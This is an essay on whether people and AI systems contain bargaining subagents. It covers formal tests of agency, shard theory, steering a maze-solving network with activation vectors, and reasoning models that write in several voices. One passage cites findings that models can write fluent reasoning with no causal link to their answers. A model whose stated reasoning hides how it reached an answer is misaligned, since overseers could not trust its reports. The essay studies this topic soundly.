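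Suppose the writing component could turn on a site blocker if the two failed to agree. This would leave the woman too annoyed to write well, so it is worth only 5 to the writing component and nothing to the browsing component. In the circuit that adds, the blocker is one more option, with a sum of 5, so the woman still stops at eleven. Bargainers would instead measure their gains from what each gets with the blocker on, which lets the writing component use it as a threat. Stopping at eleven now gives the writing component a gain of only 1, for a product of 1 × 6 = 6, while stopping at half past eleven gives 3 × 3 = 9. The woman therefore writes for another half an hour, even though the blocker is never turned on.

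This would be better evidence of bargaining than a compromise is, but a single circuit could also calculate the product. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to hide the blocker only from the browsing component. If that component had been giving way to a threat, it should go back to demanding a stop at eleven.

### Describing a system by its goal

Such an experiment makes sense only if the components are agents. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation that could help decide whether they are. It describes a system both as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and as an agent, which pursues a goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description based on how well it predicts what the system does.

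A falling stone is better described as a device than as an agent, because a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. One part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can choose good moves just by reacting to the position, without looking ahead. Even so, it is much simpler to describe that part as wanting to win than to list all its internal numbers.

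Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chooses each step based on its last step and what is in the square ahead. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it takes ten steps, each the only best step towards the red balloon, and the square ahead is always empty. Their formula for an agent gives these steps a probability of 1/11 if red is the goal, or about 1/44 if any of the four balloons could be. Suppose the triangle went up four times and right twice after a step up, and up twice and right twice after a step right. The device description then gives the same ten steps a probability of 1 in 264,600, because it has to treat the turns as unpredictable. Even with the goal unknown, the agent description makes the steps about 6,000 times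 more probable. If the triangle had followed the walls instead, the device description would have given its steps the higher probability.

The method also allows an agent to change its goal, as long as it does so rarely. If we applied it to the woman at her desk, we might count her as one agent who wanted to write and later wanted to browse. The calculation gives no reason to count her instead as two agents with one goal each.

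To test a component in this way, researchers would need to know where it begins and ends, and to record its inputs and outputs. Even then, they would learn only how best to summarise what it has done so far. A stone that happens to be the right size for a pipe stops the water perfectly, and researchers who looked only at results could mistake it for an agent.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test based on experiments. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper's example of a non-agent is a stone in a pipe, because a wider pipe would not make the stone bigger.

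The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of an icy strip of three squares and can go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, it has a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent, chance of getting the cheese. If it heads left, the chance is 30 per cent. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times out of four, the two chances are reversed, so a mouse that has learned about the ice should head left to reach the right-hand square.

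The test can also distinguish a goal from a means. An experimenter could make the mouse's position irrelevant to getting the cheese, for instance by delivering the cheese at random regardless of where the mouse is. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on whenever the room is cold. Its engineers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same about most programs that learn by trial and error, where the learning process adapts but the finished program usually doesn't adapt after training ends.

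If the woman's browsing habit fades in the two weeks after she installs a site blocker, it has adapted and passes the test, provided we count the learning as part of the habit. An inner planner that heard about the blocker on Sunday could adapt before the blocker had ever stopped it. The test therefore requires more than a thermostat can do, but less than an agent in the strong sense can. Eby's question about whether the parts in Internal Family Systems change tactics is a rough version of the same idea. It also fails to separate learning by practice from planning ahead, unless we specify how much practice the parts are allowed.

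The number of agents the procedure finds depends on how much detail the experimenter includes in the model. In a common machine-learning design, a *critic* estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor* takes the action that the critic rates highest. The critic's goal is to be accurate, and its score is minus the square of its error. If it predicts a reward of 3 and the reward is 5, it scores −4. When the model includes the critic's estimates and its score, the procedure finds two agents. When the model includes only the action, its effects and the reward, the procedure finds one. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate.

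Even in the detailed description, the actor and the critic do not bargain. The critic cannot use its estimates as a threat, because misstating them lowers its score, and the actor follows them. The procedure can also find too few agents. When a person and a robot share a goal, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent, a mistake Kenton and colleagues hope to correct.

### Does the component have its own view of the world?

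Alex Turner, an AI researcher, helped develop *shard theory*, which describes the values of people and trained AI systems as collections of "shards". A shard is a computation that becomes active in certain contexts and influences decisions. For example, a baby who has enjoyed juice may develop a juice shard. When the baby sees a juice pouch, the shard makes the baby more likely to do whatever has led to juice before. By default, a shard influences a planner that all the shards share and does no planning of its own.

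Turner said he did not want readers to think he was positing homunculi. He guesses that even the most advanced shards have no private world model that they could use in relative isolation from other shards. One reader doubted this because people's emotions affect what they remember, and different memories seem to be stored in different networks in the brain. The memory that juice tastes sweet could count as a tiny model of the world, separate from the memory that adults expect a "thank you", but it predicts only a taste. To get juice from a high shelf, the baby also needs to know about shelves, chairs and climbing, and nothing suggests that the juice shard has its own copy of that knowledge.

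Having a model of the world is closely connected to adapting to change. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives an algorithm that recovers a causal model from how an agent's best decision changes under different interventions. Roughly, the algorithm mixes two situations in varying proportions and finds the mixture at which the decision switches.

Suppose the mouse on the icy strip can go left for a crumb that is always worth 0.35 to it, or right for cheese worth 1. An experimenter sometimes removes the cheese, after letting the mouse learn how often. If the mouse stops going right when the cheese is missing more than half the time, half its usual chance of getting the cheese must be worth the same to it as the crumb, 0.35. The mouse therefore behaves as if it knows its usual chance is 70 per cent. With enough experiments of this kind, one could reconstruct much of what it knows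 about ice and cheese.

A component that adapted to many such changes would need access to a good model, but it could be sharing that model with every other component. To find out, researchers would have to interfere with one component at a time. They might, for example, make only the woman's browsing component believe that her deadline had moved from noon to three. If her writing also slowed down, the browsing and writing components would be drawing on the same information. If she browsed with less urgency but kept writing as if the report were due at noon, they would have separate models.

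The same approach could show which component finds the way around a site blocker. Suppose disabling one component removed the woman's interest in news but left her just as good at getting coffee, and disabling another made her bad at getting around obstacles to anything she wanted. The first component would be supplying a goal and the second would be the planner. If instead she could lose her skill at getting to news sites but stay just as good at getting other things, there would be a case for a second planner. Nobody can yet interfere with a human brain this precisely.

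### Awareness of the other components

*Notes on Compositional Agency* uses the term *situational awareness* for Ngo's criterion that a subagent responds strategically to its place in the wider world. A chess engine lacks it because it doesn't know that a tournament is going on or that someone may switch it off. A browsing subagent would need situational awareness to anticipate the woman's plan to install a site blocker.

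This criterion is more relevant to bargaining than the others, because a component that doesn't know about its rivals can't make them an offer. It is also the hardest to meet. Ngo concedes that crediting subagents with such awareness is speculative, and finds it less plausible the lower their level. He does it anyway because people's inner conflicts are hard to describe otherwise. But people also find it hard to describe a stubborn car without saying what it wants. Here, too, an experiment would be more informative than a description. If the browsing component knows that the writing component can overrule it, it should act differently when researchers remove that power, even before the writing component has tried to use it.

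### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that no test can settle whether a system is an agent without some prior choices, which they call a reference frame. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on a choice.

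Whether a component counts as an agent can depend on how we choose to describe it. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which we could count either as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. With a neural network, the boundary could enclose all the layers or only the last few. Whether something is the source of its own actions depends on which variables we include, as Kenton and colleagues say of their own method. We can also attribute a goal to anything. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of 20 degrees, and any behaviour is consistent with valuing every outcome at zero, since that gives no reason to prefer one behaviour to another. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing its rule.

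Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to others. The argument seems right about the word "agent", and it explains why an actor and a critic can be two agents or one. It is less damaging to claims about bargaining. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but passengers on two trains will agree about whether the trains collided. Likewise, two researchers who disagree about the boundary of the browsing component can agree about whether a change to one group of neurons altered what another group did. A researcher who uses too few variables may miss an exchange between components, or mistake a means for a goal. The remedy is to add variables that researchers can measure and change separately, as Kaplan and Craver's condition also requires.

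Abel and colleagues do not say which frame to choose, though they suggest that one guide could be how useful a frame is for prediction. Predictive usefulness would be a poor guide by itself for a claim about mechanism.

### A network that looks for cheese

Researchers can change any number inside an artificial network, whereas they cannot rewire a living brain at will. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

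They examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. A statistical model that used three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4 per cent of the time, which eliminates a little over a third of the errors. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps to it. Cheese that was close but behind a wall still had some influence, as one would expect if seeing it nearby activated a shard.

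Halfway through the network, activity passes through 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Eleven of the channels seemed to track the cheese. To check, Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, information about where the cheese is.

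Mini and colleagues could often redirect the network by changing one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage. When they set a single number in one channel to 5.5, the network tended to head for the matching place in the maze as if the cheese were there. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated the typical probability per step of going straight to it. In small mazes, the average was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all eleven. At these averages, the network would be about four times as likely to complete a direct path of 20 steps with all eleven channels changed as with only one. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. Squares far from the usual route to the top-right corner were also harder to target.

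This kind of evidence was missing for the woman at her desk. When the researchers changed a goal, the rest of the network produced moves toward the new one. The cheese-tracking channels specify a destination, and later parts of the network turn it into moves. If the channels had contained their own route-finder, changing one number would probably not have been enough to redirect the network. The result is much more consistent with a single navigation system that serves several goals than with a cheese-seeking navigator competing with a corner-seeking one.

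In another experiment, they recorded the network's activity with and without cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a second vector for the top-right corner. Adding it drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the network away. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector, they got both effects at once, and were surprised that the two didn't interfere.

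If cheese-seeking and corner-seeking bargained, we would expect some interference, because a component could demand more when its rival weakened. We would expect independent effects if the network largely adds up separate influences. The one-sided effects show that it isn't a simple sum, but a limit on how strongly each influence can act would explain them as well as bargaining would. The vectors also change activity from outside, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how the influences respond to one another without intervention.

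The eleven channels do badly on the other tests too. The trained network no longer learns, so it would not meet Kenton and colleagues' standard of adapting if, say, its "up" and "down" commands were swapped. Orseau and colleagues' method might well describe the whole network as an agent that switches between two goals, but that would not be evidence for two agents. Turner thinks the team looked for shards and found them. This is reasonable if a shard is a computation that influences decisions in some contexts, and it is consistent with his remark that shards are not homunculi. One critic of shard theory pointed out that almost any behaviour can be divided into fragments that apply in different contexts. The maze experiments are more convincing than such a division because the researchers could locate the fragments in the network and manipulate them.

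### Several voices in one text

Reasoning models, language models that write out long workings before they answer, seem at first to be much better candidates for containing subagents, because their workings are full of questions, objections and changes of mind. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, propose that these models reason by simulating a conversation between different perspectives. They used another language model to identify the speakers. In a text about rewriting a sentence, for instance, the second model identified seven, including one who came up with ideas and one who objected that a phrase had not been in the original.

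Kim and colleagues compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, on 8,262 problems. After controlling for text length, they found that the share of texts in which the model asked itself a question and then answered it was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1. To check the judge, they tested it on transcripts of real debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. The judge can therefore tell real speakers apart, but it would presumably also do well on the dialogue in a novel, where one person writes every speaker's words.

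In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. They chose feature 30939, which becomes active at expressions of surprise or realisation such as "Oh!", mostly in conversation. They then strengthened or weakened it while DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a fairly small model, solved 1,024 number puzzles. In one puzzle, the model has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

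| Feature 30939 | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the feature also produced more questions, more disagreement and more checking of results. This is good evidence that something connected with surprise affects how well the model reasons. However, weakening the feature lowered the model's accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, so its normal performance seems to depend little on this feature. Randomly chosen conversational features helped much less, improving accuracy by only about 4 points more than features unrelated to conversation. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from this particular feature rather than from conversation in general.

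A simpler explanation is that a model that writes "Oh!" or "Wait" is more likely to check its sum again, as a person working alone might be. Strengthening the feature made the model compare its result with the target almost six more times per puzzle. But in Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis, checking and three similar habits accounted for only about a fifth of the effect on accuracy. The simpler explanation is therefore incomplete, but nobody has yet shown that a society of speakers explains the rest.

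Training experiments give stronger support for the conversational format. When Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct answers and a tidy format, but not for conversation, it began asking itself questions and disagreeing with itself. They also trained models on either dialogues or monologues about the same problems before rewarding them for correct answers. After 150 steps, a model that had started with dialogues solved 40 per cent of its puzzles, compared with about 18 per cent for one that had started with monologues. Writing a dialogue seems to help a model try more approaches. Students may benefit similarly from writing out objections to their own essays, and this doesn't require extra agents in their minds.

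The speakers in these texts meet none of the conditions for bargaining. Training rewarded the whole text for a correct answer, so there is no sign that the speakers had different goals. Kenton and colleagues' procedure would assign the decisions of speakers who share one goal to a single agent. No speaker can withhold anything from the others, because the same network writes every line and can read all the earlier ones. Each line responds to earlier lines, which doesn't require predicting what another speaker would do. Disagreement increased during training, but attempts to reconcile opposing views hardly did.

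The model's written reasoning may not even reflect how it reached its answer. *What People Almost Did* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can write fluent reasoning that has no causal connection with their answer. The experiment with the surprise feature shows that the reasoning sometimes does affect the answer, but it does not show that the speakers the judge identified correspond to anything inside the network.

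Public accounts of the research have made stronger claims than the research does. The forum post *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* includes a summary with the phrase "internal debates among simulated agents". Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the texts come from a simulated group or from one mind simulating a group's discussion. They think the difference may be unclear even for people, since some psychologists believe thought develops out of conversation. The difference still matters for counting planners, because one planner can imagine many speakers.

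Newer research looks for the speakers in the network's activity instead of in its words. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) derives a direction in this activity for each of several personas and tracks how strongly each is present at every step of the reasoning. This could show whether the activity changes when the speaker in the text changes. But a direction whose strength varies is much like the cheese vector, which influenced decisions without planning anything.

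*Persona Perspectives* (2026) addresses Turner's question about private models of the world more directly. It reports that a one-sentence instruction to adopt a perspective changes how a model's concepts relate to one another, rather than only adding a direction to an otherwise fixed set of representations. For example, "liberal" functions differently under different political perspectives. A persona can therefore have something like its own view of the world. However, the instruction gives the whole model one perspective, so a further experiment would be needed to show that two such views can coexist in a model and influence each other.

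Researchers could test this with a story in which two characters want different things. Suppose a model writes a negotiation over a used car, and the buyer has privately decided to pay no more than 5,000 pounds. The researchers find where the network represents this limit and change it to 7,000 before the buyer has mentioned any figure. If the seller's next offer rises at once, the seller's lines draw on the buyer's secret, and the two characters share one model of the situation. If the offer changes only after the buyer has revealed something about the limit, the network keeps their knowledge separate, as it would have to if they were separate agents. The researchers would still have to find out whether each character has its own means of planning or both use the same one.
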